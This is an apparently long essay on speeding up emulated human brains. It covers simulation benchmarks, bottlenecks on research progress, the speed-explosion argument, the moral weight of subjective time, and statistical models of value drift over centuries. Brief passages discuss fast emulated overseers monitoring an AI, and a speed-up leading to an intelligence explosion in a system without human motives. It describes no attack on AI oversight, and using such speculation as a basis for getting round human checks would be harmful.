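
| Model | Neurons | k | Clock time for one subjective day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex (2026) | 77,000 | 22.7 | 63 minutes |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 0.03 | 32 days |
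| Whole human brain, simplified (2024) | 86 billion | 0.008 to 0.015 | 65 to 119 days |
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 0.0017 | 1.6 years |

The only model discussed here that runs faster than real time is about a millionth the size of a human brain. Its top speed rose from real time in 2019 to 20 times real time in 2023, but has since risen only to 22.7 times. Researchers hope to reach 100 times. The model treats each neuron as a single point with no branches, and its synapses never change.

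The mouse cortex simulation is the most detailed of the four, with each neuron modeled as a branching tree of many compartments. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The simulation covers only the cortex, which a caption in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes as in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, one of the scientists involved, told GeekWire that the work showed such a simulation was technically feasible, and that a realistic model would need far more experimental data.

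Models at human scale include much less biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the simplified whole brain, which Lu and colleagues ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. Brain imaging supplied the density of neurons in each region and the odds of a connection between regions, and the program generated individual connections from those odds. Neurons had an average of 1,000 inputs in the cortex but only 100 in the brainstem, which makes the model a poor starting point for studying basic drives. The simulation's speed varied with how often the neurons fired. An emulation with that property would slow down whenever its neurons fired more often, without feeling the change. The cerebellum model did reproduce one reflex, an eye movement that follows a moving scene. In early 2026, a group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany was preparing a model of 20 billion neurons, about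 the size of the human cortex, for the JUPITER supercomputer.

Whole-fly models have much better wiring. Shiu and colleagues built one in 2024 from a connection map of more than 127,000 neurons, and 91 per cent of its 164 predictions matched experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues don't give its speed, though they estimate that a modern graphics processor can handle a fly brain. Shiu's model omits hormones, most other slow chemical signals, and direct electrical links between cells. Its neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, so it has no activity to speed up between experiments.

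BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg, imitates neurons with analogue circuits that run about a thousand times faster than real neurons, and it can adjust its synapses as it runs. But each chip holds only 131,072 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that even their patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips, and 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million. Analogue circuits also make it harder to speed up a brain evenly, because their speed depends on physical components that vary slightly. Engineers have to calibrate the circuits to correct for this, and any remaining error leaves some neurons running a little faster than their neighbours.

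Learning is the most serious omission. Zanichelli and colleagues base their hardware estimates for a human brain on models without long-term synaptic change, and point out that such emulations could not form new memories. Adding long-term synaptic change would slow the emulation. The record-setting patch of cortex relies on a table of which neuron connects to which, and building it takes 130 seconds. If growing a new connection meant rebuilding the table, each rebuild would take 49 minutes of brain time at k = 22.7.

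Learning also takes hours or days of brain time to observe, and Lu and colleagues' machine would take two to four months to simulate one full day. The processes most likely to fall out of sync are therefore the hardest for researchers to observe.

Going from k = 0.01 to k = 1,000 would take a 100,000-fold improvement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the capacity of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. The improvement would take 21 years at the first rate and 68 years at the second. Larger machines and better software would shorten both times, as would computing only when a neuron fires, which Zanichelli and colleagues think could cut the work by a few orders of magnitude. Every biological detail that researchers put back would lengthen both times.

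### A body that can keep up

An emulation at k = 1,000 that reached for a cup with an ordinary robot arm would wait more than eight subjective minutes for a half-second movement. Hanson's remedy, the 7-millimetre person, rests on a scaling argument. A muscle's force grows with its cross-section, and so with the square of body height h, while the mass it moves grows with the cube. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is proportional to 1/h, and the distance a limb has to cover is proportional to h. The time to cover a distance d from rest at acceleration a is √(2d/a), which is therefore proportional to √(h × h), or h. A body 260 times shorter thus completes the same movement 260 times faster. Dividing a height of 1.8 metres by 260 gives about 7 millimetres, and dividing it by 1,000 gives just under 2, close to the millimetre-tall body in *The Age of Em*.

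Hanson's calculation assumed molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has built. Even with those, the 7-millimetre person would use about 16 watts in a body of about four cubic millimetres, and would glow with heat in air or have to live underwater to keep cool.

The tiny body can keep up with the brain, but it sends the brain signals that no human has ever had, because the rest of physics doesn't shrink with it. Measured in body heights and subjective seconds, gravity at k = 260 is 260 times weaker, so a stumble becomes a slow drift, and a sense of balance copied from a full-sized human would signal that something was badly wrong. A 200-hertz voice rises to 52,000 hertz, far above human hearing. Sight gets blurrier because the wavelength of light is large compared with so small an eye.

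A virtual world running at the emulation's pace avoids these problems, since its designers can give it ordinary gravity, sound and light. Existing tools already simulate the mechanics of bodies quite well. One simulated fly with 67 body segments learned to walk and fly in a physics engine, though an artificial neural network controlled it. Other programs model human muscles and skeletons, but developers would still have to add the glands and the liver.

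Hanson expects most emulations to work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in luxurious virtual places. An emulation that has to handle physical things could control a distant body remotely, but that part of its life would run at the body's pace. Designers can invent any world they like for leisure, but a virtual world used for work has to match the real one where it affects the job, so an engineer's virtual bridge must collapse under the same conditions as the real bridge.

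## What speed adds to ability and what it does not

Suppose the engineering works, and a person runs evenly at k = 1,000 in a virtual office with a good library. Whether to call that person a superintelligence depends partly on how the word is defined, and it matters less than what the person could get done and how soon. Bostrom's definition counts speed as one way to qualify. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that is only faster is no more intelligent. In *Re: Genius dogs*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) gave both answers, no if intelligence means smartness and yes if it means raw calculations per second.

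### A dog at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew the distinction that most later writers use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described weak superhumanity as a human-equivalent mind run at a higher clock speed. Strong superhumanity is something more, which he found hard to describe except by comparison. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and thought it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Rewiring an emulation would mean redesigning it, so an emulation that is only sped up lacks the change that Vinge thought might help.

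Vinge (1998) later applied the distinction to uploads in *Singularity*. He wrote that running them faster would produce only weak superhumanity, because they "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they were immortal, they could develop no further than their original design allowed, though they would still seem superhuman to outsiders.

The dog comparison is flawed because a thousand years of human life have added up to a great deal. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) attributes the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first mostly to time. Human brains changed little, if at all, but people made discoveries that depended on earlier ones, wrote them down, and built tools that made the next ones easier. A dog can't do this at any speed. In a 1998 collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Hanson traced the difference between humans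 and animals to language. Animals have impressive specific skills, he argued, but very little ability to abstract from their experience and pass it on.

A fast human could learn new fields, invent methods and build on the results for centuries, which a fast dog could not. But the last thousand years of progress took many millions of people, most of them born long after it began, and it was often the newcomers who threw out old mistakes. An emulation at k = 1,000 can do a thousand years of one person's thinking in a calendar year, but the speed doesn't supply the other people.

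Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, noticed that an argument some have used to show that a fast human has no intellectual limits also applies to poodles. Anyone with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by hand, one small step after another, so if a superintelligence is a computation, a fast enough person could work through it. Twenty poodles could do this too if they were trained to press a paw in response to coloured lights, then uploaded and made to run up and down a virtual tape following simple instructions. When a bored dog made a mistake, the others would outvote it and it would get a virtual shock.

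Poodles that simulated a genius would not deserve credit for the genius's ideas, and neither would a person. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who cannot understand linear algebra simulates the mathematician John von Neumann on an endless paper tape, and still doesn't understand linear algebra at the end. The simulation would also be very slow. If a brain does the equivalent of a million billion simple operations a second (a middling guess), a person sped up a million times (k = 1,000,000) who did one operation per subjective second would need 32 calendar years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thinking. The simulated mind would also have von Neumann's motives, so someone who trusted the person running the simulation would have no particular reason to trust that mind.

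It is unclear how far ordinary human understanding can go. One contributor to the 1998 comments guessed that all undamaged human beings "share the same area of comprehensibility" with every other thinking being, so that a person with enough time could follow anything. Yudkowsky doubts it, since some people never manage linear algebra, and it would be odd if the last important threshold lay just below the cleverest humans. Neither has much evidence. Still, a great deal of useful work seems to be within human understanding and undone for lack of time.

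### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

The hardware that runs one person at k = 1,000 could instead run about a thousand people at human speed, if it had enough memory to store them all. Either way, the owners get about a thousand subjective hours of thought per hour. How much work they can get done in those hours depends on how many of its steps have to wait for other steps.

Suppose a problem needs 1,000 hours of thought, and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes 200 hours. A person thinking 1,000 times faster than normal finishes in one hour. A thousand people at normal speed need at least 200 hours, and so do a million, because nobody can start a step in that chain until the previous one is finished. If the work were a thousand separate one-hour translations, the fast person and the thousand people would both finish in an hour.

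*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls this resource serial causal depth, the number of events that can happen one after another. Human brains have little of it. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps, however many billions of neurons take part. Companies run into the same limit. Yudkowsky observes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, presumably because most of the next discoveries depended on the current ones. Chess may be another case, since Garry Kasparov won a game against "The World", a large crowd that chose its moves together.

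*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task, since it can take the group's tasks one at a time. The post also gives a counterexample: people in a group know different things and approach problems differently, whereas a fast person with the wrong idea about a problem can pursue it for a very long time.

### When thinking is only part of the work

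In a related argument about machines, the computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40 per cent of the instructions in typical programs were housekeeping, which had to run in order. Even after generous improvements, this overhead would limit a computer to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors it had. The formula later named after him applies whenever only part of a job gets faster.

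Say that a project takes one unit of time at human speed and that a share p of it is thinking. The rest, 1 − p, is waiting for things that do not speed up, such as chemical reactions, deliveries and other people. At speed factor k the thinking takes p/k and the waiting takes as long as ever, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). The shares below are rough guesses at typical values for each kind of work.

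| Share of thinking, p | Possible example | Speed-up at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 | A four-year project at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Laboratory biology, with long analysis and short experiments | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 147 days |
| 0.99 | Software, with some waiting for tests and users | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 16 days |
| 0.999 | Pure mathematics | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 3 days |

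At k = 10, the three kinds of work speed up by fairly similar amounts. At k = 1,000, the mathematician's speedup is fifty times the biologist's, and raising k to a million barely helps the biologist. A project gets at least half the benefit of k = 1,000 only if it has no more than about one part waiting to a thousand parts thinking.

The biologist's 147 days would also be strange to live through. The biologist would spend just over one day thinking and the other 146 waiting, and the wait would last 400 subjective years unless someone paused or slowed the emulation.

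Mathematics belongs at the bottom of the table because, as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has it, the thinking speed of researchers is about the only thing that limits it. At the other extreme are high-energy physics and astronomy, which depend on expensive instruments that teams book around the clock. Doubling the speed of every astronomer, Yudkowsky writes, would make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Most laboratories, however, close at night so that people can sleep. If instruments were the main constraint, somebody would keep them running, so in many fields thought must be a large part of what holds things up. (It doesn't follow that thought is 90 per cent of it. A study of ageing in mice, which live about two years, can't take much less than two years.)

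The waiting time is fixed in the formula, but a fast worker would try to reduce it. With subjective decades to plan each experiment, someone might find a way to learn from one trial what others learn from twenty. People would also invest in faster instruments and robots once slow equipment became the main constraint. Nobody has had much reason to build them while slow human brains were the limit. Yudkowsky makes this point and then partly withdraws it, because building new instruments takes much longer than changing a program. A fast emulation would do its best work where the data already exist.

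### Computers that seem slow

Computers don't speed up with the emulation. At k = 1,000, a processor that completes 3 billion cycles a second completes only 3 million per subjective second, about the pace of a home computer in the early 1980s. An eight-hour overnight calculation takes eleven subjective months. Salamon's talk lists "subjectively slower computers" as an advantage. According to MIRI (2014), the institute where Salamon and Shulman worked, Salamon gave the talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011.

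Speed is an advantage for AI safety. Fast researchers have far more time to think for each unit of computing they use, so Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, expected them to favour deep theory over brute force when designing AI. They could also watch the AI they were building as it ran. If a program took ten seconds to do something, an overseer at k = 1,000 would have nearly three subjective hours to follow it.

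Salamon connects this with Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months as computers improve. Emulations speed up along with computers, so from their point of view computers never get faster and the required IQ stops falling. This reasoning holds if all hardware progress goes into running the emulations. If the owners instead devote more and more machines to an AI program, the computing available per subjective hour rises again, and so does the danger.

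An emulation also loses some ability because computers are slow relative to it. Much human cleverness now consists of getting a machine to do the tedious part, and a fast emulation would experience that help as arriving at a thousandth of the usual pace. For an engineer who relies on simulations, p may be well below its value for a mathematician. A three-month run to train a large AI model would last 250 subjective years, which might encourage emulations to work on theory or, equally, to slow themselves down and wait.

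### Hanson's case for modest gains

Even in work that is nearly all thinking, more thinking may not bring proportionally more progress. Hanson argued this in an Overcoming Bias blog post from around the time of *The Age of Em* in 2016. He was disputing a claim that a million excellent emulated researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second.

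Hanson's first objection is cost. An emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so a million of them would cost at least as much as a trillion people at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. This limits the total amount of thinking more than its speed, since a subjective hour costs about the same at any speedup k below the hardware's limits. A government or a large company could probably afford to run one person at k = 1,000.

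The argument that research has diminishing returns is harder to answer. Hanson writes that in the cases economists have measured, progress rises more like the square root of the number of researchers. A thousand times the effort would then yield about 32 times the progress, and a million times the effort a thousand times. Hanson adds that most innovation happens outside formal research, among people making and using things, and that advances in one field often depend on advances in others. If research alone drove growth, countries that spent much more on it should grow much faster, but the evidence shows at most a modest effect.

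Whether the square root applies to speed depends on what causes it. When a field doubles its headcount, some of the new people duplicate others' work, and some wait for results they need. One researcher working at double speed has neither problem, so if duplication and waiting explain the square root, doubling speed should help more than doubling headcount. If the cause is that easy discoveries run out, doubling speed helps no more than doubling headcount. A physicist in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* described this happening with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first measurements were simple enough for many laboratories, but within a decade or so a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and then destroying the material underneath.

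Another commenter there estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew, and blamed the limit on how much a field can read and absorb. The estimate relies on lists of famous discoveries, which may overlook recent ones. Limited attention would seriously hinder a single fast emulation. At k = 1,000, it could produce a career's worth of papers every two weeks, but its colleagues would take a month to referee one. In a community of emulations running at the same speed, reading would speed up as much as writing.

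Hanson's post forecast that ordinary methods would take two to four centuries to reach human-level AI in a typical subfield, and that emulation would come sooner. A reader's comment says the post "has aged badly", which is true of that forecast, but the square-root estimate doesn't depend on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, against the modest view, that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. That tenfold speed-up would transform the world. The bottleneck formula gives the same speed-up for p = 0.9 at very high speed, while under the square-root rule it would take a hundredfold increase in effort.

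Work by AI systems gives some evidence about what happens when thinking becomes fast and plentiful. In an early example, from July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. They were slow during the contest itself. Some solutions took up to three days, while the school students who compete get nine hours in all. But AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems beforehand, and a computer checked its proofs, so there was no waiting for experiments or human referees. Training on that scale is practical only when very little of the work involves waiting.

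Biology depends more on the laboratory. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It can predict in minutes or hours a shape that might take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it trained on some 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and a predicted shape isn't enough to establish whether a drug aimed at the protein will be safe, which still takes years of trials.

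In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, machines built atom by atom would probably follow very soon. Six years after AlphaFold's success at this problem, no such machines exist. The prediction hasn't strictly failed, because Yudkowsky had a superintelligence in mind and AlphaFold is not one. Still, structure prediction was only one step toward such machines, and many others remain.

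### The speed explosion

Fast emulations might use their speed to design faster computers, move onto them, and repeat. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that designers need two subjective years to double the speed of computers. At k = 1 the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run at k = 2 and need one year for the next, then six months, then three. The total is

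2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and within those four years, k passes any number you care to name, or would if physics allowed it.

A speed explosion could happen without the intelligence explosion that Good described, in which the machines get cleverer, and Chalmers points out that the reverse is also true. This matters to anyone worried about motives because a speed explosion requires no redesign. Ten doublings of speed would take an emulation from k = 1 to k = 1,024 without anyone altering its synapses.

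The bottleneck formula applies here too, because the chips have to be built. If construction that can't be sped up takes a tenth of the original two years, each doubling takes at least 0.2 years, however fast the designers think. The first ten doublings then take 5.6 years instead of four. After that, k still doubles about five times a year, but it no longer reaches infinity in finite time. Hanson estimates the hardware limit at a little over a million times human speed, which would end the process after about twenty doublings.

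The speed explosion might never start. Hanson objected in 1998 that a faster clock makes some kinds of production cheaper once, so output jumps once and need not grow faster afterwards. In a speed explosion the clock keeps getting faster, but this assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last. Hanson noted that computers had been making chip designers more productive for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the designs got harder as the designers got better. Yudkowsky made a version of the speed explosion argument in 1996, which Chalmers quotes, but by 2013 he no longer expected hardware speed to be a key factor. Processors had hardly become faster at running steps in sequence since 2004, and better algorithms looked like a quicker way to improve.

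An unaltered emulation can't use better algorithms on itself. Chalmers similarly says that brain emulation isn't clearly an "extendible" method, because past a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent. But he also expects that emulated people on fast hardware could create an AI more intelligent than any human much sooner than we could. Speed could therefore lead to an intelligence explosion in another system, which would not get human motives from a brain scan as the emulation did.

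## Living through centuries of subjective time

An emulation that does a century of research in five weeks has also lived for a century. The proof that pace doesn't matter does not show that the emulation will want the same things at the end of that century as at the start. The longest human life on record, Jeanne Calment's 122 years, would take less than 45 days at k = 1,000, and nobody has data on what happens to a human mind beyond that age.

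### Whether a faster mind has more experience

Someone who runs for an hour at k = 1,000 goes through 42 subjective days. They may or may not also have 42 days' worth of experience in the sense that matters for pleasure and pain. A headache that lasts the whole run, for example, could count as an hour of pain or as six weeks of it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* states a principle that favours six weeks. Where the length of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". The paper formulates this principle without arguing for it, but its examples show why it matters. Suppose a court sentences an emulation to four years in prison. If the court means calendar years, the prisoner might serve many subjective millennia. If it means subjective years, the sentence would last 35 hours at k = 1,000. A drug wouldn't lengthen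 the sentence in this sense. Cocaine may make an afternoon seem long, but the brain probably does about as much computing as usual and only switches between more thoughts.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache took the prison example further in *Enhanced punishment*. A British court had just given a mother and stepfather a minimum of thirty years for murdering a four-year-old they had starved and beaten, and Roache thought this almost laughably inadequate. She considered uploading such criminals and running them a million times faster, so that they served a thousand-year sentence in eight and a half hours (more precisely, 8 hours 46 minutes). A few more hours would allow several centuries of treatment, and they could return reformed the same day. Roache doubted that anyone would ever settle whether the upload was the criminal or only a copy, and she later added a note that the post did not advocate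 these punishments. One reader replied that Britain could already make prison worse with whips and starvation diets but had decided against them.

Roache's sentence is severe only if subjective years count, because by the clock it lasts one working day. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that we have no good account of subjective duration on which it would matter in itself.

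Mogensen first sets aside beliefs about how long an experience lasted. Someone who is in pain for six minutes and always believes afterwards that it was five is no better off for the mistake. If subjective duration matters, it has to be something in the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two theories of what that might be.

On one theory, we sense the pace of outside events by comparing it with the pace of our own thoughts. This would explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. The student's thoughts had presumably sped up, so the car seemed slow. But Mogensen doesn't see why a pain should be worse just because more thoughts go by while it lasts. Frightening thoughts may make a pain worse, but only by making it more intense.

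The other theory divides experience into frames, like a film, so that an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Vision seems to combine whatever arrives within windows of up to about 450 milliseconds, which is some evidence for frames. An emulation at k = 1,000 would have a thousand times as many frames an hour as a person, and if frames measured the amount of pain, it would have a thousand times as much pain. Mogensen objects to this measure because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind would have no separate frames, or one long one, so by this measure eight hours of agony might be no worse for it than a second.

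Frames could matter if pain came in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, because faster frames might pack the bursts closer together. But there is a limit to this. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, then closing every gap multiplies the pain by only

1 + y/x

If bursts lasted 30 milliseconds and gaps 20 (invented figures), the factor would be 1.67, far below a thousand. On this account, too, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time, so the account does not support the principle.

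Most people's intuition is that the speed of a simulated life doesn't change how much joy and pain it contains. Mogensen illustrates this with a thought experiment about a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does from birth to death. Engineers later replay the recording as a simulation, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Every thought and feeling is the same in both, and neither Simone could tell which she was.

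Mogensen rejects the inference that if a mind couldn't tell two experiences apart, they must add up to the same. A mind with almost no memory could feel one constant pain for one second or for two. If we pair each moment t of the short pain with moment 2t of the long one, no moment feels different from its partner, yet the longer pain is surely worse. Mogensen also rejects the argument that a fast life and a slow one must match because the computation is the same. The standard model of computation in computer science doesn't specify how long each step takes, but Mogensen takes this as a sign that the model leaves out something about the mind, not that time is irrelevant to it.

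The example of the two pains is effective against anyone who relies on what Simone can tell, but less so against someone who counts steps, because at any fixed speed an emulation needs twice as many steps for two seconds of pain as for one. A reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raised a harder problem. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between rounds of signals without slowing the signals themselves, and waiting seems no more painful than being unconscious. If so, the fast and slow Simones suffer equally when they run on the same chip, as the principle implies. Mogensen's view would then separate them only if one ran on a chip whose parts switched faster.

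Mogensen presents the argument as a challenge and admits that a better theory might answer it. Mogensen suggests a 10 to 30 per cent probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. An earlier researcher had put it at 70 per cent. *The subject in subjective time*, a reply on the same forum, argues that defenders of subjective time have mostly argued badly because they overlook the most obvious reason for caring about duration, that it measures how much of an experience there is.

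Judging the safety of a fast emulation doesn't require settling this question. Learning, habit and forgetting are changes in the state s, and the rule F produces them step by step. If an emulation studies Greek for three subjective years, it knows Greek 26 hours later by the wall clock. After a subjective decade without practice, it has forgotten most of the language. The hour-long headache may contain only an hour's worth of suffering, as Mogensen would have it, but it still leaves the emulation with the effects of six weeks of bad temper and avoiding company.

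### Memory and learning after the first century

In Extropy, Hanson suggested that very old uploads might "go crazy in some now unknown way" or just learn less and less, and *The Age of Em* builds on the second possibility. Brains, like other complex systems, grow inflexible as they adapt to one environment, so within a few subjective centuries ems can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. At k = 1,000, a career of two hundred subjective years would last ten weeks of calendar time. Retirement is cheap because retirees can run slowly, and Hanson says they resemble ghosts in many ways.

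A perfectly faithful emulation would age as a living brain does. Someone scanned at 40 might develop dementia fifty subjective years later, which at k = 1,000 is 18 days after the scan. For an emulated person to live for centuries, engineers would have to leave out the clogged vessels, protein clumps and dying cells. They would probably do so by default, since modelling decay is extra work. But leaving them out changes the rule that the brain followed, so a long-lived emulation is, strictly speaking, already slightly redesigned.

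How much of mental ageing would this remove? *Much of late life cognitive decline is not due to common neurodegenerative pathologies* (Boyle and colleagues, 2013) compared the records of 856 older people with what autopsies found in their brains. Alzheimer's disease, strokes and other common diseases explained 41 per cent of the differences in how fast people's minds had declined. The rest could have many causes, perhaps most of them also bodily.

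But some of it may come from experience itself, as Ramscar and colleagues argued in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (2014). They trained computer models on different amounts of text, and the models that had read more took longer to recognise words, much as older people do. Nothing in these models had decayed, but they had more to search through. People who know a language well also know which words don't go together, which makes it harder for them to learn arbitrary pairs. If Ramscar and colleagues are right, the inflexibility Hanson describes would set in even in a brain that never wore out. Their models covered only a human lifetime of reading, however, so they don't show whether the slowing becomes crippling at 200 years or at 2,000.

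An emulated brain is less likely to run out of memory over centuries of subjective time than it might seem. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person holds about a billion bits of usable memory by mid-life. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and concluded that each could store about 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar, 100 trillion of them could hold 470 trillion bits, or 470,000 times Landauer's estimate.

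Storing memories is easier than keeping them distinct, though. The Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory from 1982, can store about 0.14N random patterns with N neurons. Adding more makes nearly all of them unreadable, not just the newest or oldest. This is a fair illustration of how a mind might go crazy in some now unknown way. In other models, which limit how strong each synapse can get, new memories gradually overwrite old ones, so the network can keep learning forever but forgets its past.

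People seem closer to the second kind, since they forget all the time without collapsing, but they don't forget everything. In a study published in 1984, the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. Their knowledge faded for the first three to six years, and what remained then hardly changed for as long as thirty years. An emulation might therefore keep a core of early memories for a very long time, or a few centuries of later learning might wear that core away too.

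The first emulation to reach a subjective age of 300 would show some of what centuries of experience do to a mind. At a speedup of k = 1,000, that would take months. In *The Age of Em*, younger ems learn what lies ahead of them by watching older copies who do the same job, but the first to reach 300 would have no older copy to watch.

### How far values could wander

A person could keep their full mental abilities for a thousand years and still come to want different things. To see how far their values might drift, we can represent one of them, such as the weight they give to strangers' interests, as a number v.

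In the simplest model, v takes a random step each subjective year:

v(n+1) = v(n) + e(n)

Each step e(n) is as likely to go up as down, has a typical size σ, and doesn't depend on earlier steps. Many of the steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point after T years is σ√T, not σT. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so a thousand years produce about 32 times the drift of one year.

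The second model adds a pull towards some norm m. Each year the pull closes a share a of the gap:

v(n+1) = v(n) − a(v(n) − m) + e(n)

Now the further v wanders, the harder the pull brings it back, and the typical distance from the norm levels off at

σ / √(a(2 − a))

The table gives the typical drift for someone who starts at the norm, as a multiple of one year's drift.

| Subjective years | Calendar time at k = 1,000 | No pull | Pull of 1 per cent a year | Pull of 5 per cent a year |
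|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.7 days | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 37 days | 10 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 32 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 100 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

In both models, k affects only the second column. Speed is dangerous here because it makes it easy to ask for a thousand subjective years of work instead of ten.

Even a weak pull back toward a stable character would greatly limit drift over centuries, so it matters whether there is one. Personality research gives some indication that there is. If people's characters drifted freely, people would become less and less alike with age, but seventy-year-olds don't seem to differ from one another much more than thirty-year-olds do.

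Personality can change substantially even within an ordinary lifetime. In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (2019), Damian, Spengler and colleagues compared personality tests that 1,795 Americans took in adolescence and again fifty years later. On average, a trait had shifted by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), mostly toward greater maturity. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.31, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to the others and 0 that their early place did not predict their later one.

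Suppose, as a rough exercise, that everyone is pulled at a steady rate towards the average of the whole population. The correlation after T years is then (1 − a) multiplied by itself T times, and to get 0.31 after fifty years, a has to be 2.3 per cent. After a hundred years the correlation would be 0.10, and after three hundred it would be less than 0.001. The typical gap between the earlier and the later self, in standard deviations, is

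√(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation. That gives 1.17 after fifty years. The gap between two strangers picked at random, for whom r is zero, is 1.41. So the drift does level off, but it levels off at the point where the emulation is no more like its original than like anybody else.

This is probably too gloomy for an emulated adult, because adolescents change more than older people. When Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 152 studies in 2000, they found that the correlation between trait scores taken about seven years apart rose from 0.54 in the college years to 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. Scanning a sixty-year-old might therefore be a better way to get steady motives. Each person may also have a baseline they return to after a bad decade, in which case the correlation would never fall to zero. Traits are also different from values, so an anxious person can become calm and still love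 the same children.

A small Scottish study by Harris and colleagues, published in 2016, provides evidence on the other side. Teachers rated a group of children at 14, and 174 of them took part again at 77. Simple correlations between the two sets of ratings were close to zero. Teachers didn't do the later ratings, which would lower the correlations, but the result is still hard to read as evidence of a strong personal norm.

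Of the things that might supply a pull, the best candidate is the brain's own drives, such as hunger, loneliness and the pleasure of being liked. Experience changes the circuits behind these drives less than it changes opinions, and the drives keep pushing in much the same direction year after year. An emulation keeps them as long as F is right and the simulated body works. But people in general have these drives, including cruel people, so they pull an emulation towards being human but not towards being any particular human.

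Friends and spouses can also help keep a person's values stable. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed women who had become more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s and found that most were still liberal decades later, partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. An emulation would have this support only if it had companions running at its own speed. It could also try to preserve its values deliberately, for example by rereading its old letters every ten years, but only for as long as it wanted to.

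Inflexibility seems to be a defect in a worker but a virtue in a guardian. If a person changes in a random direction each year, by an amount inversely proportional to their age, their typical total drift never exceeds 1.3 times the first year's change. The Roberts and DelVecchio figures don't support this pattern, since stability levelled off after fifty instead of continuing to rise. Still, Hanson's two effects are linked, because an emulation too inflexible to learn a new trade may also be too inflexible to adopt a new morality. An emulation that keeps doing good research for a millennium must have a mind that can still change.

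*The Age of Em* predicts that ems will improve with age in most respects. Older ems will prefer peace to excitement, lie less, commit fewer crimes, and be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious. This fits the changes that Damian and colleagues measured, and it seems a reasonable prediction for the first subjective century. But the trend can't continue indefinitely. Half a standard deviation every fifty years would add up to ten in a millennium, and nobody knows what a person ten standard deviations more conscientious than average would be like.

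A pull also limits only the typical drift, and a powerful mind can do harm on an unusual day. Suppose v has levelled off and follows a normal distribution. The mind still spends about 0.135 per cent of its time more than three standard deviations out in the bad direction. That adds up to about a month in an ordinary life and sixteen months in a thousand years. At k = 1,000, those sixteen months would take about twelve hours by outside clocks.

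### Boredom

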